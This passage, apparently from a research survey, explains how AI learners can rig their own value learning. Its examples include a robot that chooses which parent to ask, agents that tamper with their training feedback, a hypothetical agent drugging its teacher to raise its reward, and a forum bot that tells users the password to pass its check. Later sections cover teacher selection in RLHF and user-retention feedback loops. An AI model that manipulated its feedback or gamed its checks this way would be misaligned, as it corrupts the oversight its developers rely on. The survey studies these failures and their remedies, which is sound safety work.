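When the parents are known to disagree, the standard robot walks to its mother and back to hear an answer it could already predict, because under its rule banking becomes certain only after she has said so. The counterfactual robot goes straight to the money, which takes one move instead of five. The detour is worse under both reward functions, so it is a small example of the sacrifice described in the theorem.

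When both parents will say "doctor", the standard robot asks neither of them. If it visited its father, the nearer parent, it would learn to fetch the stethoscope and would score 0.7. If it asks nobody, it still assigns a 50% probability to banking and expects to score 4.9 by fetching the money. The money is worth nothing under the correct goal, so the robot scores −0.1 when it could have scored 0.9.

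A robot can also choose its respondents by asking no one. This robot's parents agreed, so it had nothing to gain by choosing between them, and it avoided both. It still had values to act on, because the designers had supplied an even split as a placeholder. The robot does better by its own estimate if it avoids its parents, as long as the placeholder gives banking a probability above 8%.

A learner can bias its sample just by saving effort, even when it has no preference about which answer it will get. The robot with the coin-flip parents asks its father because he is closer, which saves two moves, worth 0.2 points. But the parents disagree half the time, and the robot then pursues a career its mother didn't choose. This lowers its true reward to 2.45, from the 5.0 it would have earned by asking her.

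These robots have only 36 possible states, and anyone with the map could work out the scores by hand. The experiment is still useful because a standard reward-based training method led the robots to avoid a parent or try to get a particular answer, though nobody programmed either strategy.

### Feedback tampering

Everitt and Hutter (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, analyze the same problem causally. They say an agent tampers with feedback when it influences the feedback that trains its reward function, for instance by stopping the user from giving any or by manipulating the user into giving feedback that raises the agent's reward but doesn't help the user. They distinguish this from rewriting the reward function itself, perhaps by hacking the program that computes it, and from feeding the function false inputs, as a robot would by taping a picture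 over its camera. Armstrong and colleagues describe riggability as similar to an incentive for feedback tampering.

Everitt and Hutter draw a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects and look for routes from the agent's actions to its reward. If a route runs from an action to the feedback and from there straight to the reward, the agent may gain by tampering with the feedback. If every route from the feedback to the reward passes through the agent's later choices, the feedback is useful to the agent only as information. The agent may then have reason to seek better feedback, but not to seek a particular answer.

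Their example is a grid where the agent can take training from an expert or a fool. The task is to collect diamonds and leave rocks alone, but the fool's feedback rewards collecting both. An agent that adopts whatever standards its trainer has can score higher by going to the fool.

One remedy, which readers of Armstrong's indifference proposal had also suggested, is to treat feedback as evidence about what the user really wants. The agent then no longer gains by picking a convenient trainer, but the designers have to tell it in advance how reliable each source is. Everitt and Hutter note that if the designers tell it the expert and the fool are equally credible, it may ask both and average their answers. It can't check the result against the user's true wishes, because it never observes those directly.

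### Learning what would have been said

The counterfactual robot uses a different remedy, which can make any learning process uninfluenceable. Armstrong and colleagues explain it with the example of an agent told to maximise a reward function written in an envelope. The agent can't change what someone wrote there an hour ago, but it can write the function itself if its instructions refer to whatever the envelope will contain an hour from now. The designers can instead refer to what the envelope would have contained in an hour if they had never switched the agent on. The agent can still write its own message, but this gives it no information about what would otherwise have been there.

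Formally, the designers choose a default policy $\pi_0$, and the correct reward function is the one the agent would have learned by following it:

$$P(R\mid \eta_{\pi_0},\mu)=\sum_h P(h\mid\pi_0,\mu)\,P(R\mid h,\rho)$$

The agent has to work out which goal it would have learned by following the default policy, but it doesn't have to follow that policy. It can then pursue the goal in any way it likes. If it can't predict what the goal would have been, it has a reason to find out, which is why the counterfactual robot with the coin-flip parents walks all the way to its mother.

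The remedy stops the robot from choosing which parent to ask, but whoever sets the default now makes that choice. Here the default was to walk east, straight to the mother, so the mother's answer always counts as right, although nothing in the mathematics favours her. If the default had been to walk west, the father's answer would always count as right, and the robot that knows its parents disagree would fetch the stethoscope for 0.9 points instead of the money for 9.9. With the coin-flip parents, the robot that visits its father would earn the full 5.2, and the robot that visits its mother would drop to 2.25. The experiment can therefore show that the standard robot departs from the default, but not that the default leads to the right parent.

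Tossing a coin between the parents by default would let the one who recommends banking win every disagreement, even though it looks fairer. When the parents disagree, each career has a probability of one half, and the robot maximises the average of the two reward functions. Half of ten is more than half of one, so it chooses the money. Banking wins because the designers happened to score it on a larger scale. The robot has no influence over this result, but the designers have decided how to aggregate the reward functions without noticing.

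Everitt and Hutter's version of the remedy has the same feature. Their safe default policy stays in the left half of the grid, where the agent can meet only the expert. The counterfactual agent therefore uses the expert's feedback even if it has since met the fool. This outcome is right only because somebody already knew who the expert was and where to find them.

Everitt and Hutter also point out that a counterfactual agent may ignore a correction that the user wouldn't have made under the default policy. Suppose the mother says "banker", watches the robot at work in the bank, and changes her mind. Her new opinion doesn't count if she would have kept her first answer had the robot come to her and done nothing more. The agent has no reason to push the mother towards an answer, but it might interrogate her to find out what she would have said. They add that reasoning about hypothetical histories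 can take a lot of computation.

*Learning and manipulating learning* applies the same idea to a riddle about two guards, one who always lies and one who always tells the truth. An AI wants to know whether people prefer cake or death. If it asks a guard at random and believes the answer, that counts as proper learning, even though the guard may be the liar. If it first works out which guard is honest and then believes that one, it can manipulate the process. For example, if it foresees that the honest guard will say "cake" but death is easier to provide, it can stop its enquiries just before it becomes certain or, before asking, force the guard to say "death". The post's remedy is to use what the honest guard would have said if the AI had asked immediately. So an uninfluenceable process can find the truth less reliably than a riggable one, at least if nobody exploits the riggable one.

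### Correction while the system runs

Armstrong and colleagues concede that a learning process will almost certainly be riggable if people can modify it while it runs. Designers therefore have to decide a great deal in advance, but people usually want to modify a system after finding that they decided something wrongly. Armstrong and colleagues suggest looking for compromises that are "almost unriggable" but easier to specify and change.

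Everitt and Hutter propose an agent that learns in an uninfluenceable way but plans as though its learning process will never change. The agent then has no reason to resist or provoke a change to that process. If its inferences go wrong, its designers can replace the learning process with a simpler one that just takes the reward function they give it.

Another limit is that "ask a parent" is a usable rule only if the system has definitions of "ask" and "parent", a problem Armstrong and colleagues leave outside the scope of their paper. The omission matters because a child who can decide that a favourite uncle counts as a parent, or that a leading question counts as asking, can again influence which answer it gets.

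Small additions to a system's abilities may also make a safe design unsafe. *Rigging is a form of wireheading* describes a bot that guards the private section of an online forum. The bot earns reward for admitting users who have the right to enter, and it identifies them by asking for the password. The design is safe if the bot can only search for users and ask them for the password. But if it can say anything to them, it can tell a user the password and then ask for it. The bot has then made that user qualify for entry without altering the check.

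### Replies and later definitions

A comment on *Learning and manipulating learning* argues that the mathematics is probably a dead end, because the formal property doesn't guarantee what its name suggests. Suppose the designers fix the reward function in advance as the amount the agent's human teacher smiles. The learning process is trivially unriggable, since no action can change that goal, but the agent still has a strong reason to drug the teacher. The commenter would add conditions that treat the teacher's state of mind as separate from the rest of the environment. The commenter is right that uninfluenceability does not protect the teacher. But the agent in this example hasn't influenced what it learns. Its designers gave it a bad goal, which can happen even when the learner is neutral.

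The same commenter worried about agents whose priors rule out influence that is actually possible. This seems the more serious problem, because whether an agent counts as "uninfluenceable" depends on what it believes. A robot that wrongly believes its parents always agree meets the definition. It will ask its father because he is nearer, hear "doctor", and conclude that its mother would have said the same. The father's proximity has then determined what the robot learns, and the formal test does not detect this.

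Later work mostly tries to remove the incentive to tamper instead of making the learned values independent of the agent. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020) has people judge an action chosen separately from the one the agent takes. If the agent's action interferes with the feedback, that action gets no special credit, because the feedback applies to the separately chosen one. The paper proves guarantees for two such algorithms and reports that experiments in a simulated 3D environment strongly support them.

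*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) generalises several earlier approaches, including that of Armstrong and colleagues. An agent's designers mark part of the world as delicate, such as users' preferences, and train the agent to maximise only those effects on its reward that don't pass through that part. The agent then has no incentive to control people's preferences, but it isn't trying to leave them alone either. In the earlier example, it would have no reason to drive away the users with old phones or to notice if they left.

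The word "uninfluenceable" also has a second meaning. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) applies it to a setting in which the AI's policy has no effect on how the reward function changes over time. This describes the people, whereas the 2020 definition describes the learning process, so either can hold without the other. Parents who will never change their minds are uninfluenceable in the 2024 sense, but their child can still choose which one to ask. A child who could talk its parents into anything has influenceable parents in the 2024 sense, but its learning process is uninfluenceable in the 2020 sense if the child adopts whatever its mother would have said without persuasion.

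## Choosing the most informative human teacher

The child in the previous section could pick its own goal because it could pick which parent to ask. Some designers want a system to choose whom it asks, because human answers cost money and some people answer more reliably than others. Most systems ignore these differences. *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2023) points out that three influential RLHF projects modelled all their feedback as coming from one person, despite finding that raters and researchers disagreed 23% to 37% of the time.

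### The rationality parameter

Researchers in this field call a respondent a teacher, and they describe each teacher's reliability with a number called the rationality parameter, $\beta$. (It is unrelated to the $\beta$ that measured the strength of training earlier.) If $R$ is the true reward function, the chance that a teacher prefers item $i$ to item $j$ is

$$P(i\succ j;\beta)=\frac{e^{\beta R(i)}}{e^{\beta R(i)}+e^{\beta R(j)}}$$

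This is the Bradley–Terry formula with $\beta$ added. A teacher with $\beta=0$ chooses at random. If $i$ is worth one point more than $j$, a teacher with $\beta=1$ picks $i$ about 73% of the time, and one with $\beta=5$ picks it more than 99% of the time. Any teacher with a finite, positive $\beta$ makes more mistakes when the items are close in value.

Barnett, Freedman and colleagues (2023), in *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers*, use this formula to pick a teacher. Their learner starts with a probability distribution $P(w)$ over the possible weights $w$ in the reward function. At each step it draws two items at random and works out how accurate its beliefs would be, on average, after hearing from each teacher. It then asks the teacher with

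$$\beta^*=\arg\min_{\beta}\ E_{w\sim P(w),\ I\sim P(I\mid w;\beta)}\big[\mathcal M(P(w\mid I),w)\big]$$

Here $I$ is the teacher's answer, $P(w\mid I)$ is what the learner would believe after hearing it, and $\mathcal M$ measures the error in those beliefs. The learner knows neither the answer nor the true weights in advance, so it averages over both. Barnett and colleagues try two error measures, mean squared error and log loss. Mean squared error is larger when the beliefs are further from the true weights, and log loss penalises the learner for giving the true weights a low probability.

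### Why the most rational teacher isn't always the best

Suppose A is worth slightly more than B. A perfectly rational teacher always picks A, and would do the same if A were worth much more. A less rational teacher sometimes picks B, and the frequency of these mistakes shows how small the gap is.

Fisher information measures how much one answer reveals about the size of the gap. Here it is $\beta^2p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the teacher's chance of picking the better item. For a gap of one point, it is about 0.20 when $\beta=1$, peaks at about 0.44 near $\beta=2.4$, and is below 0.005 when $\beta=10$. A nearly perfect teacher therefore reveals about a hundredth as much about the gap as a moderately fallible one. *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2024) bases its selection method on this quantity and proves that the most rational teacher isn't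 necessarily the most informative.

Barnett and colleagues tested their method on simulated restaurant recommendations. The learner had to learn how much cleanliness, spiciness and vegan options matter by asking 21 teachers whose rationality, $\beta$, ranged from 0 to 4. In 100 runs of 100 questions, each run with a different set of true weights, choosing teachers by expected error worked better than choosing them at random, always asking the most rational one, or always asking one with $\beta=1$. The learner began with reliable teachers, who could tell it which features were good or bad, then moved to less reliable ones to learn how much each feature mattered.

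These teachers made mistakes exactly as the formula predicts, and the learner knew every $\beta$ in advance. Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that real people also have systematic biases. If someone always picks the restaurant listed first, the learner can't tell from their mistakes how close two restaurants are in value.

### The hidden utility bandit

Freedman and colleagues also account for the cost of asking a teacher. They adapt the multi-armed bandit, a standard problem in which a gambler repeatedly chooses among slot machines ("arms") with unknown payouts. In their version, the hidden utility bandit, the agent sees which item an arm produces but not how much utility the item has. On each turn, it can either pull an arm and collect the hidden utility or pay a teacher to compare two items. It tries to maximise its total utility minus what it pays, with later amounts counting for less.

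Their example is a program that recommends conferences to a PhD student. Application papers are worth 8 points to her, benchmark papers 5 and theory papers 1. One conference publishes 80% application papers and 20% theory, for an average of 6.6. Another publishes 20% application papers and 80% benchmarks, for an average of 5.6. If application papers were worth 6 instead of 8, the second conference would have the higher average, 5.2 to 5.0, even though she would rank the three types in the same order. The program therefore needs to know how much better one type is than another, and a fallible professor might help it learn this.

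The active teacher selection algorithm simulates possible futures to decide whether an answer would improve its later choices enough to justify asking. Freedman and colleagues ran it on 20 such tasks, with 25 runs of 1,000 steps each. The algorithm obtained more reward and estimated the utilities more accurately than algorithms that gathered feedback for a fixed period and then stopped. A version that could decide when to ask, but not whom, usually failed to identify the best conference.

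The comparison may overstate the algorithm's advantage. The three professors had $\beta$ values of 0, 0.01 and 50, and the fixed-period alternatives learned from the professor with 0.01. That professor would prefer a paper type worth three points more than another only 50.75% of the time, which is close to chance.

Freedman and colleagues also simulated a COVID-19 vaccine trial. The arms were vaccine A, vaccine B and no vaccine, and the items were patients' symptoms. The "teachers" were a symptom survey costing $1.20, an antigen test costing $42 and a PCR test costing $62, with $\beta$ values of 0.36, 1.32 and 2.54 based on published estimates of their sensitivity. Assigning patients at random without testing them earned slightly more than active selection, but didn't reveal which vaccine worked better. Active selection found the better vaccine with few tests, while the fixed-period methods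 also found it but spent too much on tests.

### The assumption of one correct reward

Medical tests suit this model well because a patient is either infected or not, so if a survey and a PCR test disagree, one of them is wrong. Restaurant preferences fit it less well, since two people who disagree can both be right about what they like.

Both papers assume that all teachers share one reward function and differ only in noise and, in the bandit, cost. Barnett and colleagues prove that, under this assumption and with enough random questions, the learner's beliefs converge on the true reward function as long as every teacher's $\beta$ is positive and finite. The choice of teacher therefore affects how quickly and at what cost the system learns, but not what it eventually learns.

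Barnett and colleagues leave teachers with different reward functions, such as different tastes in restaurants, to future work. Freedman and colleagues say that combining different values is an open problem outside their scope. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* explains when the restriction to teachers with shared values matters. Choosing raters for their expertise makes sense if they supply evidence about a fact, but they need no special qualifications if they are supposed to show what a community thinks, as in a poll.

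### When sixty people prefer X and forty prefer Y

Suppose an assistant can answer in style X or style Y, and 60 of 100 people prefer X while 40 prefer Y. When asked, people who prefer X name X 90% of the time, and people who prefer Y name Y 99% of the time, perhaps because the second group has thought about it more. The system has measured everyone's reliability on an uncontroversial question. It assumes that one style is correct for everybody and initially assigns X and Y equal probability.

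If the AI asks someone from the X group, it expects to end up 90% sure of the answer, with an expected log loss of 0.47 bits. If it asks someone from the Y group, it expects to end up 99% sure, with an expected log loss of 0.08 bits. It therefore asks the Y group and almost certainly hears "Y". After two such answers, it puts the odds in favour of Y at 9,801 to 1, so it has little reason to ask anyone else.

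If the system had asked all 100 people once and counted their answers equally, it would have found about 54 answers for X. But asking everyone isn't enough to learn X if the system weights the answers by reliability. An answer from the X group multiplies the odds of the value it supports by 9, and one from the Y group multiplies them by 99, so one answer from the Y group counts slightly more than two from the X group. On average, the X group gives 48 more answers for X than for Y, and the Y group gives 39 more for Y than for X. Those 39 count as much as 82 answers from the X group, so the system still learns Y.

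The system chooses a teacher based on its current beliefs and each teacher's reliability, not on which answer would be convenient. If the X group had been more consistent, the same rule would have led it to X. According to its own beliefs, the system even satisfies Armstrong's conservation equation, because it considers both answers equally likely before asking. But someone who knew the two groups could have predicted the result. Like the robot that wrongly believed its parents always agreed, this system has a false belief that makes its choice of teacher look harmless.

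Asking people in the X group more questions could expose the mistake. The system expects them to be wrong one time in ten, but if Y were correct for everyone, they would be wrong nine times in ten. The system won't discover this if it has stopped asking them. Designers could reserve some questions for people chosen at random, although those answers will be less informative on average.

Another way of measuring reliability would give the opposite result. Freedman and colleagues show how to estimate $\beta$ from the probability $P$ that a teacher picks the worse of two items:

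$$\hat\beta=\ln\left(\frac1P-1\right)$$

Calibration requires someone to know which item is worse. If the designers use X and Y themselves to calibrate the system, and assume that X is better, then a person who says "Y" 99% of the time gets a $\hat\beta$ of about −4.6. The model doesn't allow negative values, so the closest permitted value is zero, the same as for someone who answers at random. Such consistent people would then seem useless as teachers, and there would be no reason for the system to ask them.

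### Choosing for information or for reward

A system can choose a teacher for the information in the answer or for the reward the answer will let it earn. Suppose style X is easy to produce and would earn the assistant 10 points, while Y would earn it only 1. A riggable learner of the kind in the previous section would ask the X group to hear "X". A learner using Barnett and colleagues' method would still ask the Y group, because the method's measure of error doesn't depend on what the assistant can earn. Liu and colleagues' method also selects for information.

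All these published methods choose teachers for the information they provide. This is less obvious for the hidden utility bandit, because its agent maximises reward and asks a teacher only when the answer is worth more than the reward lost by asking. But the model treats utilities as fixed facts that no question can change. An answer is useful because it helps the agent choose better by a standard that already applies, whereas the child's question changed the standard.

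This removes the motive to seek a convenient answer, but if people who prefer X charge more for their time, a cost-conscious agent will still ask fewer of them, even if they are just as reliable. Freedman and colleagues warn that estimates of rationality could vary with seniority, education or cultural background, and that a biased system might ask some groups too rarely. They suggest auditing the estimates and putting fairness constraints on who gets asked. Someone would then have to decide how often the system should ask each group, which requires knowing the target population.

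### Selection and weighting in later work

Liu and colleagues extend the method to choose the question and the teacher together, and allow a teacher's reliability to vary by topic. They tested it on PRISM, a dataset that records who rated each chatbot response. They sorted the raters into 14 groups and the questions into 22 topics, and estimated each group's reliability on each topic. They fitted one shared reward function with a budget of 5,000 comparisons and used its scores to choose among existing responses. The chosen responses had an average human rating of 69.7, compared with 68.7 when both questions and raters were picked at random. In a second setting the gap was about half a point, and choosing only the raters did slightly worse than picking both at random.

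The test comparisons came from a random split of the same dataset, so a reward function that no longer matched most raters' values would probably have scored badly. But these averages combine all the groups, so they can't show whether the reward function fit one group better by fitting another worse. The model also treats any difference in values between groups as a difference in reliability.

Other recent work selects responses instead of people, which leaves the set of raters unchanged. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) looks for the most informative responses to annotate, and reports matching or beating standard methods with as little as one-sixth of the annotated data.

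Ordinary quality control can also select for certain values. According to *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025), one of OpenAI's four criteria for selecting data labellers was agreement with its own researchers. That would be a poor way to choose labellers meant to represent the public.

*How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) models a careless rater as someone who sometimes chooses at random, and assumes that all careful raters have the same probability of preferring each response. A company that judged raters' care by how often they agreed with others could mistake a thoughtful dissenter for a careless worker.

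Dissent can also be discarded after it is collected. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), an open dataset for training reward models, collected three to five ratings per sample and averaged the three that agreed most. It left a sample out of reward-model training if even those three differed widely. Suppose three of five raters favour response A by 2 points and two favour response B by 2 points. The average of all five is 0.4 in favour of A, but this rule records 2, the same as if all five had favoured A by 2 points.

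### Methods that keep disagreement

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* argues that statisticians must first decide what to estimate. This could be the average person's reward function, a separate one for each group or individual, or a compromise that is robust to disagreement. In the example above, people don't share a single reward function, so estimating one more accurately doesn't help.

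*Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) trains a model to imitate particular annotators. For each item, the training rewards the model for producing the target annotator's label and explanation instead of another annotator's. Disagreement then helps the model tell people apart. This method could preserve the 60 preferences for X and 40 for Y among the 100 people above, but only if the system had collected examples from all of them. Someone would still have to choose an aggregation rule.

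A model's output can also reflect disagreement among people. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) describes three forms of pluralism that Sorensen and colleagues proposed in 2024. In this example, an "Overton" model would present both styles as reasonable, a "steerable" model would use whichever the user wanted, and a "distributional" model would use X 60% of the time. The distributional model is the most exposed to biased selection, because it has to get the proportions right. An Overton model only needs feedback from enough people to include both views.

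Agis Lerner and colleagues gave demographic groups equal weight by training a separate classifier on each group's judgements and combining the classifiers equally. This predicted the judgements of people at the intersections of groups better than a single classifier that counted every annotation equally. Equal weights stop a group from gaining influence just because the system asks it more often. But they would turn the 60–40 majority for X into a tie, so they don't reproduce the population's views either.

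### Whether selection shifts the learned values

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, measured how the makeup of the respondent group affects the trained model. They asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate responses to gender-related prompts. They then trained versions of seven models on different groups' ratings, using the same number of ratings from each group in a comparison. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 5.0 percentage points higher on emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives' ratings. Models trained on women's ratings did 3.4 points better on toxicity than those trained on men's.

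Ali and colleagues also found that keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than training on majority votes. Some of this difference may come from having more data. The full dataset had 5,475 toxicity ratings of 1,761 prompt–response pairs, so taking majority votes would leave at most 1,761 labels, less than a third as many.

These experiments show that the choice of raters can change how a model behaves. But the researchers chose the groups themselves, so the results don't show which groups an algorithm that selects for informative answers would choose. The PRISM experiment did use an algorithm to choose, but it measured only overall accuracy and quality.

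Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, offer a tool that could help connect the two. It estimates how giving one rating slightly more weight would change a reward model's error on a chosen set of test comparisons. They used it to find ratings that favoured long or flattering answers, and human reviewers judged 47 of 100 flagged samples to be mislabelled. The results depend heavily on the test set. If it contained only the Y group's answers, the tool would tend to flag the X group's ratings as harmful. With a separate test set for each group, researchers could see whose values each additional rating favours.

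A direct test would select raters from the same divided population twice, once with an algorithm and once at random, and compare the resulting reward functions group by group. PRISM records who gave each rating, so researchers could try this without collecting new answers.

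## When dissatisfied users leave the training data

The algorithms in the previous section chose whom to ask. Most commercial systems instead learn from whoever uses the product, and people who are dissatisfied with it tend to stop using it. The mix of respondents can therefore change even though nobody is choosing them.

Performative prediction is any case in which deploying a model changes the data its owner collects next. *Dynamics of Learning under User Choice* (Narang, Dean and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes cases where the same people change their behaviour in response to the model from selection, where the data change because different people supply them.

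### Retraining on whoever stays

*Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) starts with the example of speech recognition. If a speech recogniser makes more mistakes with minority accents, people with those accents are more likely to stop using it. The company then has fewer recordings of them for training the next version, which may work even worse for those who stayed.

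Their model proceeds in rounds. Let $\lambda_k^{(t)}$ be the expected number of users from group $k$ in round $t$, and let $\mathcal R_k(\theta^{(t)})$ be the average loss, or error, that the current model $\theta^{(t)}$ causes them. Then

$$\lambda_k^{(t+1)}=\lambda_k^{(t)}\,\nu\big(\mathcal R_k(\theta^{(t)})\big)+b_k,\qquad \alpha_k^{(t+1)}=\frac{\lambda_k^{(t+1)}}{\sum_{j}\lambda_j^{(t+1)}}$$

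The retention function $\nu$ gives the fraction of users who stay, which falls as their loss rises, and $b_k$ is the number of newcomers to group $k$. Next round's users are those who stayed plus the newcomers, and $\alpha_k$ is group $k$'s share of them. The company then retrains the model to minimise average loss over these users, the standard method, known as empirical risk minimisation. Because every user counts equally, a group that has shrunk has less influence on the next model.

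### Two groups and one number

In the paper's smallest example, the system learns a single number. Hashimoto and colleagues treat this as a statistics problem, but the number could also be a value, such as how blunt an assistant should be on a scale from −1 (gentlest) to +1 (bluntest). One group of users wants −1 and the other wants +1. If the assistant is at $\theta$, a user who wants $Z$ has a loss of $(\theta-Z)^2$, and a fraction $e^{-\text{loss}}$ of such users stay. The average loss among current users is lowest when $\theta$ is the mean of what they want.

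With equal groups, the mean is 0. Every user has a loss of 1, and $1/e$ of them, about 37%, stay. If each group has 1,000 users and gains 632 newcomers per round, just enough to replace those who leave, the assistant could remain at 0 forever.

Now suppose that chance leaves $1000(1+\varepsilon)$ users who want bluntness and $1000(1-\varepsilon)$ who want gentleness, where $\varepsilon$ is small. Retraining moves the assistant to $\theta=\varepsilon$. The blunt group's loss falls to $(1-\varepsilon)^2\approx 1-2\varepsilon$, so the fraction that stays rises to about $(1+2\varepsilon)/e$. In the next round the group's size is

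$$1000\left[\frac{(1+\varepsilon)(1+2\varepsilon)}{e}+1-\frac1e\right]\approx 1000\left(1+\frac{3}{e}\,\varepsilon\right)$$

The same calculation for the gentle group gives $1000(1-3\varepsilon/e)$. The imbalance therefore grows by a factor of $3/e$, about 1.10, each round. If the assistant stayed at 0, the factor would be $1/e$, and the imbalance would fade as balanced newcomers replaced the people who left. The other $2/e$ comes from the assistant's move towards the larger group.

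Starting from 1,050 users against 950, the formula gives:

| Round | Users who want bluntness | Users who want gentleness | Learned value |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 1,050 | 950 | 0.050 |
| 1 | 1,058 | 948 | 0.055 |
| 2 | 1,065 | 943 | 0.061 |
| 3 | 1,073 | 938 | 0.067 |
| 10 | 1,158 | 888 | 0.132 |
| 20 | 1,534 | 777 | 0.327 |
| 30 | 2,920 | 687 | 0.619 |

Nobody changed their mind during these 30 rounds, and the newcomers were evenly split throughout. Because 632 new people keep arriving, the gentle group levels off at about 644, nearly all of them newcomers who will soon leave. But the blunt group keeps growing, so the gentle group's share tends to zero and the learned value tends to +1. Meanwhile, the average error falls from about 1.0 to 0.62, so a company that watched only the average would think its assistant was improving.

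From an exact tie, chance is as likely to tip the assistant towards −1 as towards +1, so its expected value stays at 0. But from 1,050 against 950, the formula predictably moves it towards +1, whereas an assistant that stayed at 0 would have brought the groups back to equal size. So even though nobody is rigging the process, it is riggable and therefore not neutral.

### When the midpoint is unstable

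Hashimoto and colleagues derive a general condition. If $k$ groups have equal sizes and equal losses, a small imbalance will grow whenever

$$\rho_{\max}\big(\nabla L\,H^{-1}\nabla L^{\top}\big)>\frac{1-\nu(\mathcal R)}{-\nu'(\mathcal R)/k}$$

The left side measures how much a small change in the mix of users can raise one group's loss. $\nabla L$ lists the slopes of the groups' losses at the current model (here 2 and −2), $H$ is the curvature of the average loss (here 2), and $\rho_{\max}$ is the largest eigenvalue of the resulting matrix (here 4). The right side measures how strongly the flow of users holds the mix in place, which is $2(e-1)$, or about 3.4. Since 4 is larger, the midpoint is unstable. The inequality $4>2(e-1)$ rearranges to $3>e$, so it agrees with the growth factor above.

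The result depends on how readily people leave. If the fraction that stays is $e^{-s\times\text{loss}}$, the growth factor becomes $(1+2s)e^{-s}$, which drops below 1 once $s$ exceeds about 1.26. At $s=2$, about 86% of users at the midpoint leave every round, and the evenly split newcomers restore the balance. The drift therefore requires a fair number of users to stay, as well as some to leave.

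A system that follows the majority is less stable. If the loss is the absolute error $|\theta-Z|$, the best estimate is the median, which jumps to the larger group's value as soon as that group is one person ahead. Hashimoto and colleagues point out that no retention function can make the midpoint stable with this loss.

They also simulated a classifier with two groups of users. One boundary works well for both groups, but the boundary that is best for either group alone is right only half the time for the other. Each group started with 1,000 users and gained 1,000 per round, and users left in proportion to the classifier's mistakes. Random fluctuations eventually left one group slightly smaller, and retraining then favoured the larger one. After 500 rounds the sample contained almost nobody from the smaller group. In most runs that group's accuracy began to fall quickly only after about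 300 rounds, so an early audit could have found that the system served both groups equally well.

### Training for the worst plausible mix

The remedy that Hashimoto and colleagues propose is distributionally robust optimisation (DRO). Instead of minimising average loss over the users it has, the system minimises the highest average loss it would have under any plausible reweighting of those users:

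$$\mathcal R_{\mathrm{dro}}(\theta;r)=\sup_{Q:\,D_{\chi^2}(Q\|P)\le r}\mathbb E_{Q}[\ell(\theta;Z)],\qquad r=\left(\frac{1}{\alpha_{\min}}-1\right)^2$$

Here $P$ is the current mix of users, $Q$ is a reweighted mix, $\ell$ is the loss, and $D_{\chi^2}$ measures how far $Q$ is from $P$. In practice, training ignores users whose loss is below a cut-off and penalises the square of any excess above it.

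The designers need $\alpha_{\min}$, a lower bound on the smallest group's share, but they don't need to know who belongs to which group or even what the groups are. Hashimoto and colleagues prove that no group at least that large can have an average loss above the worst-case loss $\mathcal R_{\mathrm{dro}}$. If $\mathcal R_{\mathrm{dro}}$ also stays low enough in each round, every group's share remains above $\alpha_{\min}$ in the next. Hashimoto and colleagues concede that it is hard to verify in practice that $\mathcal R_{\mathrm{dro}}$ stays low enough.

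In the bluntness example, DRO keeps the assistant at 0 as long as the smaller group's share is at least $\alpha_{\min}$, because the worst mix consists entirely of the group with the higher loss. The imbalance then shrinks by about 63% each round. In the two-cluster simulation, DRO with $\alpha_{\min}=0.2$ kept the minority's accuracy at about 80%.

Protecting a smaller group means guarding against far more extreme mixes of users. The radius $r$ is 16 for a group with a 20% share and 9,801 for one with a 1% share. With a large radius, a few unusual users can dominate training even if they have nothing in common. Hashimoto and colleagues warn that an adversary could attract extra weight by creating high-loss data that look like a neglected minority.

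DRO also changes the aggregation rule. If 90% of the target population wanted +1 and 10% wanted −1, the mean would be 0.8, but DRO would still choose 0. Departures don't move the learned value because it doesn't depend on the groups' sizes. Hashimoto and colleagues connect this to the philosopher John Rawls's principle of giving priority to the worst-off, and acknowledge that objections to the principle also apply to their method. A designer who wants the population's average view would need another remedy.

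### The autocomplete experiment

To test DRO on people, Hashimoto and colleagues built autocomplete systems from 366,361 tweets in two dialects, African-American English and Standard-American English. They trained one system by the standard method and one by DRO on each of five mixtures, in which African-American English made up between 10% and 90% of the tweets. They then assigned 1,000 workers from the crowdwork site Amazon Mechanical Turk to each copy out ten tweets in one of the dialects, using one of the ten systems. Afterwards the workers rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5 and said whether they would keep using the system.

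DRO raised median satisfaction for the minority dialect from 3.7 to 4.0 and retention from 0.70 to 0.85. It slightly lowered both for the majority dialect. If a group's retention $\nu$ and arrivals $b$ are constant, its size settles at $b/(1-\nu)$, so the minority's gain in retention would double the group's size.

The experiment did not observe anyone leaving. The researchers inferred retention from workers' yes-or-no answers and simulated the later rounds, because a live test would have cost too much. The workers also stood in for speakers of a dialect by copying tweets. Their answers may overstate how many users would actually leave, since *How Do Terms of Service Influence Social Media User Dynamics* (2026) found that most people who announced they were leaving a platform only posted less for a while or soon resumed posting.

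### Fairness rules that shrink a group

Zhang, Tekin and colleagues (2019), in *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making*, show that several common fairness rules don't protect the smaller group. Their model can describe a lender who approves everyone above a threshold score, where two groups of applicants have different score distributions. They consider three rules: the same threshold for both groups, the same approval rate, or the same rate of wrongly approving people who won't repay.

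If people leave when decisions about them are inaccurate, then under any of these fairness rules a group that starts to lose share will keep losing it. The lender has to compromise between the groups, and minimising total error moves the compromise towards the larger one. In the simulations, one group could come to dominate the system even when more newcomers came from the other. Without a fairness rule, this lender could give each group its own best threshold regardless of the group's size, so in this model the rule creates the feedback. The decline can accelerate if the decisions also gradually change each group's make-up.

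A fourth rule, which gives both groups the same average loss, keeps their shares in line with their arrivals. If loss determines who leaves, equal losses mean equal departure rates. But the rule would fail if people left for another reason, such as being refused a loan they could have repaid. It also lets the lender equalise losses by serving the better-off group worse. Zhang and colleagues conclude that designers need to understand why users leave before choosing a fairness rule. Their paper also gives a method for finding a suitable rule when the departure process is known.

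### Several competing systems

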